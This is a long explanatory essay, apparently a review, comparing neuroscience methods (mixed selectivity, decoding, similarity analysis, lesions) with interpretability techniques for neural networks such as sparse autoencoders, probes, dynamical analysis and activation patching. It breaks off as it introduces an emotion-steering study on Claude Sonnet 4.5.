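Neurons with one clear preference are less common than the famous examples suggest. Many neurons respond to a mixture of apparently unrelated things, a property that neuroscientists call mixed selectivity and interpretability researchers call polysemanticity. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) studied it in the prefrontal cortex, which is at the front of the brain and takes part in planning and short-term memory. They could still read information about the task from the population after excluding the individually selective neurons, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability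 Needs a Logic of Inference*. A researcher who looked only for clear tuning curves would have discarded cells that carried much of this information.

Mixing can be useful in itself. Suppose an animal sees two cues, each black or white, and must turn left if they differ and right if they match. One neuron fires when the first cue is white, and another fires when the second cue is white. A third neuron multiplies each of their signals by a weight, adds the results, and decides by comparing the sum with a threshold. No choice of weights lets it succeed. The sums for the two cases where the cues differ add up to the same total as the sums for the two cases where they match, so the first two sums can't both be above the threshold while the other two are both below it.

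Adding a neuron that fires only if both cues are white solves the problem. If the first two neurons have a weight of 1 and this one has a weight of −2, the sum is 1 when the cues differ and 0 when they match. The extra neuron has to combine the cues non-linearly, because one that only added the two signals would contribute nothing new. The responses of the first two neurons put the four cases in a plane, and the non-linear neuron lifts one of them out of it. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes this effect in recordings from monkeys doing a memory task. Non-linear mixing gave the population's activity more dimensions, and the number of distinctions a simple readout can make grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

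*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a task of this type in mice, where the correct turn depended on the combination of two cues. Cells in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about the combination on trials where the mouse turned the wrong way. The mice may therefore have relied on that information, although comparing correct and mistaken trials cannot show that it caused their choices.

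### Superposition

A network might also mix features for a different reason, which is that it has more features to store than units to store them in. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. The smallest example has three features, A, B and C, and only two units. The activations of two units define a point in a plane, so each feature can have its own direction there, 120 degrees from the other two:

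A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are active, the network adds their directions. To calculate how strongly a feature is present, it multiplies each unit's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces any negative result with zero. If only A is active, the two activations are (1, 0). The result for A is 1, and the results for B and C are both −0.5, which become zero. All three results are exactly right, even though the three features share two units.

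| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readings for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme fails when features are active at the same time. When A and B are both active, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, and when all three are active, they cancel out. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 1% of the cases where any is active, compared with 57% if each is active half the time. Superposition therefore works well for rare features, and most of the things a language model might need to represent, such as a particular bridge, are absent from nearly every sentence.

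A tuning curve for unit 1 would be accurate but confusing. The unit's activation rises for A and falls for B and C, so it seems to respond to unrelated things, even though the network distinguishes the three features. The features lie along directions that don't match the unit's axis, and in some parts of a transformer single units may have no special status. The example proves only that superposition is possible. To find out whether a real network uses it, researchers need a way to recover the directions from the activations.

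### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Neuroscientists already had a suitable tool in sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed in 1996 as an account of the visual cortex. Sparse coding describes every image as a sum of elements from a large dictionary, and learns the dictionary from the images themselves. "Sparse" means that only a few elements are in use at once, which is the condition under which superposition works.

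A sparse autoencoder applies this idea to the activations of a network. It is a second, much simpler network, and it works in two steps. An encoder turns a list of activations, h, into a longer list of feature strengths, z, most of which are zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild h by adding up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths:

z = f(W₁h + b₁)  and  ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, f removes negative values, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

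‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activations, and the second penalizes each active feature. A larger α gives descriptions with fewer features but more error. Many recent versions, known as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each token.

In the triangle example, a good dictionary would contain A, B and C. Full sparse coding would also correct the misreading of A and B together, because the smallest non-negative amounts that rebuild the point (0.5, 0.87) are one A and one B. It finds these amounts by running a new search for each input. An autoencoder's encoder has to compute them in one step, and no choice of weights lets it recover every single feature and every pair correctly while also outputting zero when nothing is active. Researchers accept some error in exchange for speed because they need to process millions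 of tokens.

The objective doesn't measure meaning, so people or other language models label the features afterwards by looking at the text that activates each one. The method has become popular because its results have been encouraging. Hu and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders produce features that are easier to interpret than single units, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature came from a sparse autoencoder. Researchers can also use such a feature to steer a model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that an autoencoder using 64 features per token reproduced 89% of the variance in the activations of one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

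Researchers also use sparse autoencoders on brain recordings, and a group at Harvard was developing them before the method became popular for language models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ba, Matias and Tolooshams (2025) describe a related network that separates the overlapping signals in a single neuron. Dopamine neurons, for example, respond both to the value of an event and to how much it stands out, and the method splits their activity into these two components. Ba and colleagues ask whether the components they found are the true ones, a question that applies equally to language models.

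### Would another run find the same features?

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights. If the features it finds belong to the language model, a second run from different random weights should find them again, but often it does not. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared two runs on Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and found that they shared only 30% of their features.

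Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, each with a dictionary of 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature from one run reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Two features counted as the same if the angle between their directions was less than about 46 degrees. Directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are rarely that close by chance. When Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random as a control, no pair of dictionaries produced a match at this threshold. They also found that matched features usually became active on the same tokens.

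The share of stable features depends on the design of the autoencoder as well as the language model. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2. The oldest and simplest design uses the objective above, which penalizes active features. JumpReLU instead learns a separate threshold for each feature.

| Design | Features in use per token | Variance reproduced | Stable features | Unstable features |
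|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for use | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

The simplest design is by far the most repeatable, but it leaves out more of the network's activity. Longer training helps only up to a point. With TopK, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Lim and colleagues found a larger failure in Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, where about 64% of features were stable when the autoencoder used 64 per token, but only 3% when it used 256. The layer they studied has just 512 activations, so using 256 features per token is hardly sparse, and most of that autoencoder's dictionary was never properly used.

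Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from the rebuilt activations harmed GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable features can arise when, in parts of the activation space, separate runs of an autoencoder learn different directions within a shared subspace, much as two people can draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. To test whether this could cause the instability, they built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Separate runs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the subspace from one run described the unstable features of other runs well. However, its effective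 size was around 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable features, and the researchers do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

Repeating a run with the same settings does not show whether the features depend on those settings. Leask and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that features change with the size of the dictionary and argued that they are not the canonical units of a network. For example, a small dictionary might have one feature for punctuation where a larger one has separate features for commas and full stops. Neither would be wrong, but the claim that "the model has a feature for punctuation" would partly reflect the dictionary size the researcher chose.

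A convincing label also doesn't show that a feature reflects something the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and an automated procedure still produced explanations that scored well. Few of the features reappeared from run to run, so repeating the run revealed a problem that the scores had missed.

Repeat runs take more compute as models grow, so Lim and colleagues looked for a way to tell stable from unstable features using a single run. Six statistics from that run let them do this fairly well. Given one feature of each kind, their method ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% using the feature's frequency alone and 50% by chance. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction was to its neighbours'. Isolated features were less reliable, although the researchers had expected the opposite.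 The method worked almost as well on Pythia models up to 410 million parameters, and somewhat less well on GPT-2.

These models are small by current standards. Even Llama 3 8B has less than 1% as many parameters as Mistral Large 4, so the results show that instability is common in small models but not whether it worsens in the largest ones. All of these figures also come from retraining the autoencoder on the same language model. A feature that reappears in such a test may still be an accident of that model's training. Similarly, most of the units in Gurnee's comparison had no counterpart in other models. There is some evidence that larger patterns carry over between models. Lan and colleagues (2024), cited by Lim and colleagues, found that the feature spaces of different language models resemble one another, especially in the middle layers.

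## What do patterns across many units reveal?

A pattern of activity can carry information that no single unit or neuron shows. Suppose a brain scanner takes readings from two small blocks of tissue while a person looks at pictures. Three faces give readings of (2, 1), (5, 4) and (8, 7), and three houses give (1, 2), (4, 5) and (7, 8). Because both readings rise and fall together, the best cut-off on either block alone sorts only four of the six pictures correctly. Subtracting the second reading from the first gives +1 for every face and −1 for every house, which sorts them all.

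### Decoding

Functional MRI, the usual way to scan a working human brain, measures blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons. Early studies asked where the signal went up or down. In multi-voxel pattern analysis, researchers ask instead what information the pattern across voxels contains, as He and colleagues explain in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*. To find out, they train a decoder, which is usually a simple classifier that gives each reading a weight and adds up the results:

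score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score means "face" and a negative one means "house". In the example above, the weights are 1 and −1, and b is zero. Interpretability researchers apply the same kind of classifier to a network's activations and call it a probe.

| Step | Brain scan | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Present labelled inputs | Pictures of faces and houses | Sentences with singular and plural subjects |
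| Record a list of numbers for each | Signal in every voxel of a region | Activation of every unit in a layer |
| Fit the weights on some of the inputs | Separate faces from houses | Separate singular from plural |
| Test on the remaining inputs | Compare accuracy with 50%, the chance level | Compare accuracy with 50%, the chance level |

Neuroscientists have used decoders to show that the human hippocampus, a region important for memory, carries information about location, and that the meaning of heard language is spread widely across the brain. Interpretability researchers have used probes to find the nested structure of grammar in language models. They have also found that features of meaning are easiest to decode from a transformer's middle layers.

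Decoders can also reveal how a system arranges its information. In work described by He and colleagues, Bernardi and others trained a decoder on some conditions of a task and tested it on others. Such a decoder can succeed only if the difference it learned points in roughly the same direction in the new conditions. Bernardi's group found that the brain kept different aspects of the task in separate subspaces, so that downstream neurons could read out each one independently.

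However, a decoder can be perfectly accurate while using only a small part of the activity. An encoding model works in the opposite direction, predicting the activity from a list of known features. If grammar and word meaning together predict 40% of the variation in a layer, researchers know that the other 60% remains unexplained. Encoding models are common in neuroscience but rare in interpretability, and He and colleagues recommend them for finding such gaps.

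### Comparing systems by what they treat as alike

Representational similarity analysis requires only a set of inputs, whereas decoding requires a researcher to choose in advance what to look for. Neuroscientists proposed similarity analysis in 2008 to compare recordings from different types of brain imaging, whose measurements can't be matched one to one.

The researcher shows a system the same inputs, records its response to each, and calculates the distance between every pair of responses. For responses x and y across n units, the ordinary straight-line distance is

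d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²)

Suppose we show a cup, a shoe and a lamp to two networks, A and B, that each have two units. Network B's responses are network A's responses rotated by 45 degrees.

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Shoe | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Lamp | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

A physiologist recording single units would describe these networks differently. In network A, unit 1 responds equally to cups and lamps and ignores shoes. In network B, unit 1 rises for cups, falls for shoes and ignores lamps. But the distances are the same in both networks, and together they form the dissimilarity matrix:

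| | Cup | Shoe | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Shoe | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To compare two systems, the researcher lists the distances above the diagonal for each, here 1.41, 1 and 1, and correlates the lists. If the distances are d₁, d₂, … in one system and e₁, e₂, … in the other, with averages d̄ and ē, the similarity is

r = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(eᵢ − ē) ÷ √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² × Σ(eᵢ − ē)²)

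Networks A and B score 1, the highest possible value. A network that placed the cup and the lamp furthest apart, with distances of 1, 1.41 and 1, would score −0.5 against either. Real studies use many more inputs because three distances could agree by chance.

The method's main advantage is that researchers don't have to match up units, so they can compare two layers of different sizes, two networks that started from different random weights, or a network and a brain. Samborska and others used it within the brain and found that the prefrontal cortex represented what several tasks had in common, while the hippocampus related this to the current task.

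The method ignores rotation, which is useful for these comparisons but hides differences in how individual units respond. If the next layer takes its input from unit 1 alone, networks A and B can both pass on the difference between a shoe and a lamp, but they pass on different numbers. A researcher tracing a circuit needs to know which unit connects to what, and the matrix doesn't contain this. The result also depends on the distance measure. Many researchers use one minus the correlation between two response patterns, which rotation generally changes, so two systems can be identical by one measure and different by another.

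A related method, canonical correlation analysis, finds directions in two sets of activations that rise and fall together. Barrett and colleagues describe how Raghu and others used a version of it to follow image networks through training. The layers nearest the input reached their final form much earlier than the later ones. Raghu's group used this finding to save computation by freezing the early layers partway through training.

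### Reducing many dimensions to a few

A layer with 4,096 units has activity in 4,096 dimensions, which nobody can picture. Principal component analysis, or PCA, looks for a smaller number of directions that capture most of the variation. The researcher subtracts the average response from every response, then finds the direction along which the results vary most. This is the first principal component. The next component is the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. If σₖ² is proportional to the variance along component k, that component's share of the total is

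σₖ² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

In network A, the average response is (0.67, 0.67), and the first component runs from the shoe to the cup. The shoe lies at −0.71 along this component, the lamp at 0 and the cup at 0.71. The component accounts for 75% of the variance, and the remaining 25% separates the lamp from the other two objects. In network B, unit 1 already has these values for the three objects, so it happens to coincide with the first component. PCA recovers the same arrangement from both networks.

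Brain recordings often have far fewer important dimensions than neurons. This might only mean that the neurons' activity is correlated, but an experiment by Sadtler and others suggests that the dimensions also limit what an animal can do. Animals controlled a device through a decoder that translated their recorded neural activity into the device's behaviour, and the researchers then changed the decoder. The animals could learn a new decoder only if it required patterns of activity within their usual low-dimensional space.

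### Activity as a path

A brain's activity changes from moment to moment, and so does the activity of a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself. Both fit the Hopfieldian picture, in which a system's activity is a point moving through a space of states. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) showed how to use this picture to find out how a trained network works.

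They began with the places where the point stops. If F(x) is the speed and direction of movement at state x, a fixed point is a state where F(x) is zero. To find fixed points, a computer starts from many different states and reduces

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is zero only at a fixed point. In their two-dimensional illustration, x₁ changes at the rate (1 − x₁²)x₂ and x₂ at the rate x₁/2 − x₂. At (0.5, 0.5) the rates are 0.375 and −0.25, so q is about 0.10. At (1, 0.5) both rates are zero. States near (1, 0.5) move towards it, which makes it an attractor. The origin is also a fixed point, but states approach it along one direction and leave along another, as water might run down to a mountain pass from the peaks on either side and then off into the valleys. Such a point is a saddle.

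Sussillo and Barak applied the search to a network of 1,000 units with three inputs. Each input occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the network had to remember the sign of the latest pulse from each, so there were 2³ = 8 possible memories. Starting from 600 states the network had visited, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory, 16 were saddles with a single direction of escape, and the other two had no obvious use.

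To check whether the network used a saddle when it switched between memories, the researchers sent it increasingly large pulses. Larger pulses moved the network's state closer to the saddle, until the state passed it and moved into the next memory. Nobody had designed these saddles, and some pairs of memories had more than one between them. The analysis explained the activity of 1,000 units using a few landmarks such as these saddles.

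*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to judging whether a review is positive or negative. In a network trained on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variance in activity, while an untrained network's activity had many more dimensions. The researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a line. The network kept a running total of sentiment as its position along this line, with positive words pushing the state towards one end, negative words pushing it towards the other, and neutral words barely moving it. Its slowest-fading pattern of activity lasted about 1,000 words, much longer than the average review of about 175 words.

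They found the same mechanism in four types of recurrent network and three sets of reviews. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), it also extends to tasks with more categories. Two categories need a line, three need a triangle, and N need the equivalent shape in N − 1 dimensions. This account comes close to the short but accurate description that Lillicrap and Kording doubted anyone would find, although sorting reviews is a simple task, and even counting positive and negative words works fairly well.

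Researchers can replace a network's complicated equations with simple linear ones only near a fixed point. Sussillo and Barak argued that this can also work around slow points, where the network's state moves very little. *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics*, which favours another approach, objects that the linear equations aren't valid around slow points and that the cut-off for calling a point slow is subjective.

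### Can researchers study a transformer in this way?

A transformer has no feedback within a single pass, so researchers must choose what counts as time. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treated depth as time. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the residual stream at the last token, twice in each of the model's 32 layers. Each passage became a 64-step path through a 4,096-dimensional space. The paths followed a similar course when projected onto two principal components.

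Fernando and Guitchounts then moved the state to other points in this two-dimensional picture and let the model continue. When they moved it at layers 7, 15 or 23, the path tended to return towards its usual course. When they moved it at the first layer, the path often ended up far away, and moving it at the last layer had an even more drastic effect. They suggest that the model develops stable channels that may correct errors, and compare them to attractors.

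The evidence for this is thin. The baseline path for these tests came from a single short prompt. The inserted states were made up of two principal components and an average, so they lacked whatever the other dimensions normally carry, and Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such interventions may be unrealistic. A return to the usual path also may not be a correction, because later layers make larger changes to the residual stream and might carry many different starting states to the same region. The comparison with recurrent networks is loose too, because each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so the next layer may change a state that one layer leaves unchanged.

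Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, took a more exact approach. For three language models, they calculated how a tiny change in each number of the residual stream at one layer would alter each number at the next. They combined these effects across layers to estimate what would happen to a change made at the start. They summarised the result as an effective number of dimensions, which would be 10 if changes in 10 directions came through equally strongly and all others vanished.

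For Llama 3.1 8B, the answer was about 7 out of 4,096. For OLMo 3 7B, whose developers also released its earlier versions, it was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so training caused much of the narrowing. This suggests that changes in most directions early in the model have little effect on the end. It doesn't mean that seven numbers could replace the residual stream, because the measure applies only to tiny changes and gives almost no weight to directions with weak effects.

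### Does the system use what researchers can decode?

That result matters for probes, because a probe works equally well on directions that affect the output and directions that don't. Suppose the next layer in network A takes its input only from unit 1. Unit 2 is 0 for the cup and 1 for the shoe and the lamp, so a probe can use it to recognise cups without error, but changing unit 2 would not affect the output. Training improves a network's outputs and often doesn't penalise information that the network doesn't use.

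Hu and colleagues distinguish the information a system represents from the information that later stages of its computation use, and they cite evidence that the two can differ in both brains and artificial networks. Grootswagers and others (2018) could decode a picture's category from activity in broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of the activity patterns predicted how people categorised the picture. Ravichander and others (2021) found that language models can encode properties of language that their training task does not require. Elazar and others (2021) found that a probe's accuracy on a property does not necessarily reflect how important that property is to the model's behaviour. These results show that information that can be decoded is not always used, but they do not show how often this happens.

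Neuroscientists have compared decoding with behaviour to test whether the brain uses the information they can decode. *Decoding the Brain*, a critique of pattern analysis, describes an early study in which Williams and others scanned people while they distinguished shapes. They reasoned that if people were relying on the shape information in a region, it should be easier to decode on trials they got right. The experiment gave one of the first signs that behaviour does not depend on all the information researchers can decode. A match between decoding and behaviour is better evidence of use than decoding alone, but it is still a correlation. To show that a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change or remove it and see whether the output changes.

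The choice of probe also affects the answer. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, may miss information that the network contains. For instance, it could not detect whether the two cues in the earlier turning task matched if it had only the two neurons that each signalled one cue. But a more powerful probe, given enough layers and training data, could learn to recognise faces from raw pixels, so its success would reflect the probe's abilities more than the network's. He and colleagues propose building probes that resemble the real connections between a network's components. Engineers can do this because they know the weights, whereas a neuroscientist usually has to guess what information the next brain region can use.

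Even a successful probe doesn't explain the steps of the computation. He and colleagues quote the neuroscientists Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Pamela Douglas, who wrote that decoding "reveals the products, not the process of brain computation". If researchers can decode the subject's number from layer 10 but not from layer 5, they know roughly where to look for the process but not what it is.

### How a simple description can mislead

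PCA and similarity analysis have a related weakness, because both give more weight to whatever produces the largest differences in activity. Suppose a network represents colour with activations three times as large as those for shape, but the next layer multiplies the shape signal by three, so both properties affect the output equally. If both vary equally often and independently, colour still accounts for 90% of the variance, since variance grows with the square of the signal. The first principal component would show only colour, and two objects that differ in colour would be three times as far apart as two that differ in shape. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the network relies mainly on colour. Sparse autoencoders can have the same bias, because their training penalises the squared error in the rebuilt activations.

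The share of variance a summary captures also depends on how common each property is in the test inputs. Suppose a language model represents two properties equally strongly, in directions at right angles, and one occurs in half of all texts but the other in only one text in 1,000. The variance of a yes-or-no property that occurs with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the common property and about 0.001 for the rare one. A summary that omits the rare property therefore still captures 99.6% of the variance. On new texts where each property occurs half the time, the same summary captures only 50%.

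The rare property might be the one that matters most, such as a sign that the user is asking for something dangerous. Summaries do fail in practice, as in The Transmitter's example of one that broke down on a new kind of data. To guard against this, researchers need to test a summary on data chosen to differ from the original and run the network with the summary in place of its full activity, even if the summary captures a high share of the variance.

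### What changes in larger models?

Population methods give the argument from size some support, because the descriptions they produce stay manageable as networks grow. A dissimilarity matrix for 100 inputs contains 4,950 distances whether the network has a thousand units or a million. A linear probe needs only one weight per unit, plus a constant.

Wider layers, however, make false positives harder to avoid. A linear probe on n units can fit any yes-or-no labels, even random ones, for up to n + 1 inputs, unless the activations line up in a special way. A probe on the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B could therefore fit random labels for 4,097 inputs, and a probe on a layer four times as wide could fit them for about 16,000. Testing on new inputs exposes this error, because a probe that has only memorised random labels will do no better than chance.

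Larger models also give researchers more places to look. Someone who probes 32 layers for 100 properties runs 3,200 tests. If none of the properties were present, about 160 tests would still pass at the usual 5% threshold. With 100 layers, about 500 would pass. Statistical corrections can deal with this too, if researchers report every test they ran.

Neither remedy helps when information is present but unused. A language model might need information about whether a subject is singular to choose a verb, but not to convert a date from one format to another. A probe could find that information in both cases even though it matters in only one. Because different tasks may require different information, the more tasks a model can perform, the more of what it represents is likely to be unused during any one of them. A claim that a network "uses" some information should therefore name the behaviour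 that depends on it.

It is unclear whether the share of unused information rises with model size. Fernando and Guitchounts did not compare small models with large ones, but their results suggest that the share depends on more than size. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B both have 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, but the effective number of dimensions remaining at the end was about six times as high in OLMo.

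## What do lesions and stimulation reveal?

Researchers have to interfere with a brain or network to find out whether it uses a piece of information. Neurologists began by studying patients with accidental brain damage. Some patients who lost a patch of brain tissue to a stroke or gunshot wound also lost one ability but kept others, and doctors inferred from this what the patch had done. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) explains why such cases are hard to interpret. Strokes follow blood vessels rather than the borders between brain areas, patients differ in age and health, and researchers often test them weeks or years after the injury, when the rest of the brain may have reorganised.

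Animal experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher chooses where and when to intervene. A drug can silence a small area for minutes or hours, and light can switch genetically altered neurons on or off within milliseconds. Stimulation makes neurons fire instead of silencing them. Both silencing and stimulation have equivalents in artificial networks, where researchers can also run a third kind of experiment that is barely possible in animals.

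| In a brain | In a network | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion or temporary silencing | Ablation: remove a part's activity | Does the behaviour suffer without this part? |
| Stimulation | Steering: push activations along a direction | Does more of this activity change the behaviour? |
| Almost no equivalent | Activation patching: insert activity from another input | Does this difference in activity explain a difference in output? |

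A researcher can ablate exactly the chosen units in an artificial network and undo the ablation completely. But there are different ways to "remove" a unit. Suppose a unit's activation normally varies between 9 and 11. Setting it to zero moves it by about 10, five times its usual range, and gives later layers an input they never received in training. The network might fail because of this disturbance, even if it didn't need the information the unit carried. Setting the unit to its average of 10 instead removes its information about the current input while keeping the activation at a normal level.

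### Swapping activity between two runs

Activation patching makes a more specific change. Suppose a researcher wants to know which components of a language model distinguish "The capital of France is" from "The capital of Italy is". She runs the model on the France prompt and saves its activations. Then she runs it on the Italy prompt, but replaces one component's activation with the saved one, and measures how far the output moves from Rome towards Paris. If D is the model's score for Paris minus its score for Rome, the effect is

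(D with the patch − D for Italy) ÷ (D for France − D for Italy)

If D is 4 for France, −4 for Italy and −2 with the patch, the patch has restored 2 ÷ 8, or 25%, of the difference. This percentage depends on the measure. If the researcher converts the two scores into probabilities, the probability of Paris is about 98% for France, 2% for Italy and 12% with the patch, so the patch has restored only about 10% of the difference. Hu and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Nanda (2024) in which the results of patching varied with both the measure and the way the researchers altered the prompt.

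To do the same in an animal, a physiologist would have to record every neuron in an area while the animal looked at one picture, then impose exactly that activity while it looked at another. Current techniques are far from able to do this.

Patching can also run in the other direction. Inserting a component's activity from the France run into the Italy run tests whether that activity is enough to produce "Paris", while inserting its activity from the Italy run into the France run tests whether "Paris" depends on it. Their results can differ, most obviously when the network has a backup component that can also produce "Paris".

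### What does a dissociation prove?

When a lesion impairs one ability, researchers want to know whether it spares others. If damage to one area impairs task A but not task B, they call the result a single dissociation. If damage to a second area impairs B but not A, the two results form a double dissociation.

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of people with damage confined to the brain's language areas, who had severe difficulty with language but could still do arithmetic, reason, and work out what other people believe. These cases are strong evidence that arithmetic can survive without intact language areas. They do not by themselves prove that the brain has a separate system for arithmetic, because language might need more of a resource that both share. For example, if language needs 80 units of the resource and arithmetic needs 50, damage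 that reduces the supply from 100 to 60 will impair only language.

A patient with the opposite pattern would rule out this explanation, because any supply of a single resource that is enough for the task that needs 80 units is also enough for the task that needs 50. A double dissociation therefore supports the claim that each task depends on something the other needs less or not at all. It doesn't show that the tasks use separate systems, because two tasks could share 95 of their 100 steps and lesions to the steps they don't share could still produce a double dissociation.

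### Finding a language network in a language model

To locate the human language network, neuroscientists scan a person reading sentences and then strings of made-up words, and select the brain regions that respond more strongly to the sentences. Both involve looking at letters, so the difference should reflect language.

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same contrast to language models. They used 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words from the human studies, with 12 words or non-words in each, and recorded every unit at the output of every transformer block. Each unit then received a score, Welch's t, which measures how clearly its response separates the two conditions:

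t = (m₁ − m₂) ÷ √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activations for sentences and non-words, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. A unit that averages 1.2 for sentences and 0.8 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, scores about 4.4. The researchers ranked all the units in a model and selected those with the highest scores. Llama 3 8B has 32 blocks with 4,096 units at the output of each, or 131,072 units, so the top 1% contains about 1,310. The ranking does not depend on a unit's location, whereas the scanner version relies on neurons with similar functions being close together.

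The researchers ablated the selected units in ten models. As a control, they ablated the same number of units drawn at random from the rest, repeating the draw three times. Without the control, a drop in performance might only show that networks work badly when any 1% of their units are missing.

All the intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". After losing its top 1% of language units, Mistral 7B mostly repeated the word "fool", but after losing random units it still completed the sentence correctly. The table gives average scores on three sets of language tests for the three model families tested at two sizes.

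| Model | Intact | Without 0.125% (language units) | Without 1% (language units) | Without 1% (random units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 69.2 | 61.0 | 49.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 74.8 | 54.2 | 41.5 | 72.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.4 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |

In one of these tests, a model chooses the better of two nearly identical sentences. Llama 2 13B's accuracy fell from 85% to 51%, close to guessing. Ablating random units usually lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points, although Gemma 2B lost more than nine.

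The effect shows no steady trend with size. In all three families, the larger model lost fewer points than the smaller one when the researchers removed 0.125% of units, but when they removed 1%, the larger Gemma and Llama 2 models lost more. Models of similar size also differed, with Llama 3.1 8B losing 21 points and Llama 2 7B losing 32. The largest model in the study has 13 billion parameters, and AlKhamissi and colleagues caution that specialisation may look different in larger models, such as those with 70 billion.

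The experiment is good evidence that the selected units matter much more for language than typical units do, but weaker evidence that language is their function. The units with the clearest preference for sentences might also have unusually large activations, in which case removing them would disturb the network more than removing random units, whatever their function. A stricter control would match the two groups for size of activation. The site of the ablation also makes the result harder to interpret, because a block's output is the residual stream, and zeroing one of its entries deletes everything the earlier blocks had added there. Similarly, surgeons who remove brain tissue can also cut nerve fibres that only pass through it.

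Lesioned language models also don't show the dissociation between language and arithmetic seen in patients. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a language model receives every task as text, so a model that can no longer understand sentences can't do arithmetic problems posed in words either. A patient who has lost language can show in other ways that they can still calculate.

The researchers then tried two more contrasts from brain research. They compared hard sums with easy ones to find units for demanding reasoning, and stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or maps to find units for social reasoning. The first contrast found specialised units in only three of ten models and the second in four. The arithmetic contrast worked in Phi-3.5 Mini, whose score on a mathematics test fell from 40% to 32% without the selected units but was about 42% without random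 ones. In Qwen2.5 3B, removing either set lowered the score from 49% to between 39% and 40%. On questions about false beliefs, this model's score fell from 82% to 77% without the units selected for social reasoning, but to 47% without random ones. The social contrast used only ten stories of each kind, which is enough to locate the corresponding network in people but may be too few for a language model.

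### Stimulating an emotion concept

Researchers can test what some activity does by removing it (ablation) or adding more of it (steering). Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic steered the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026).

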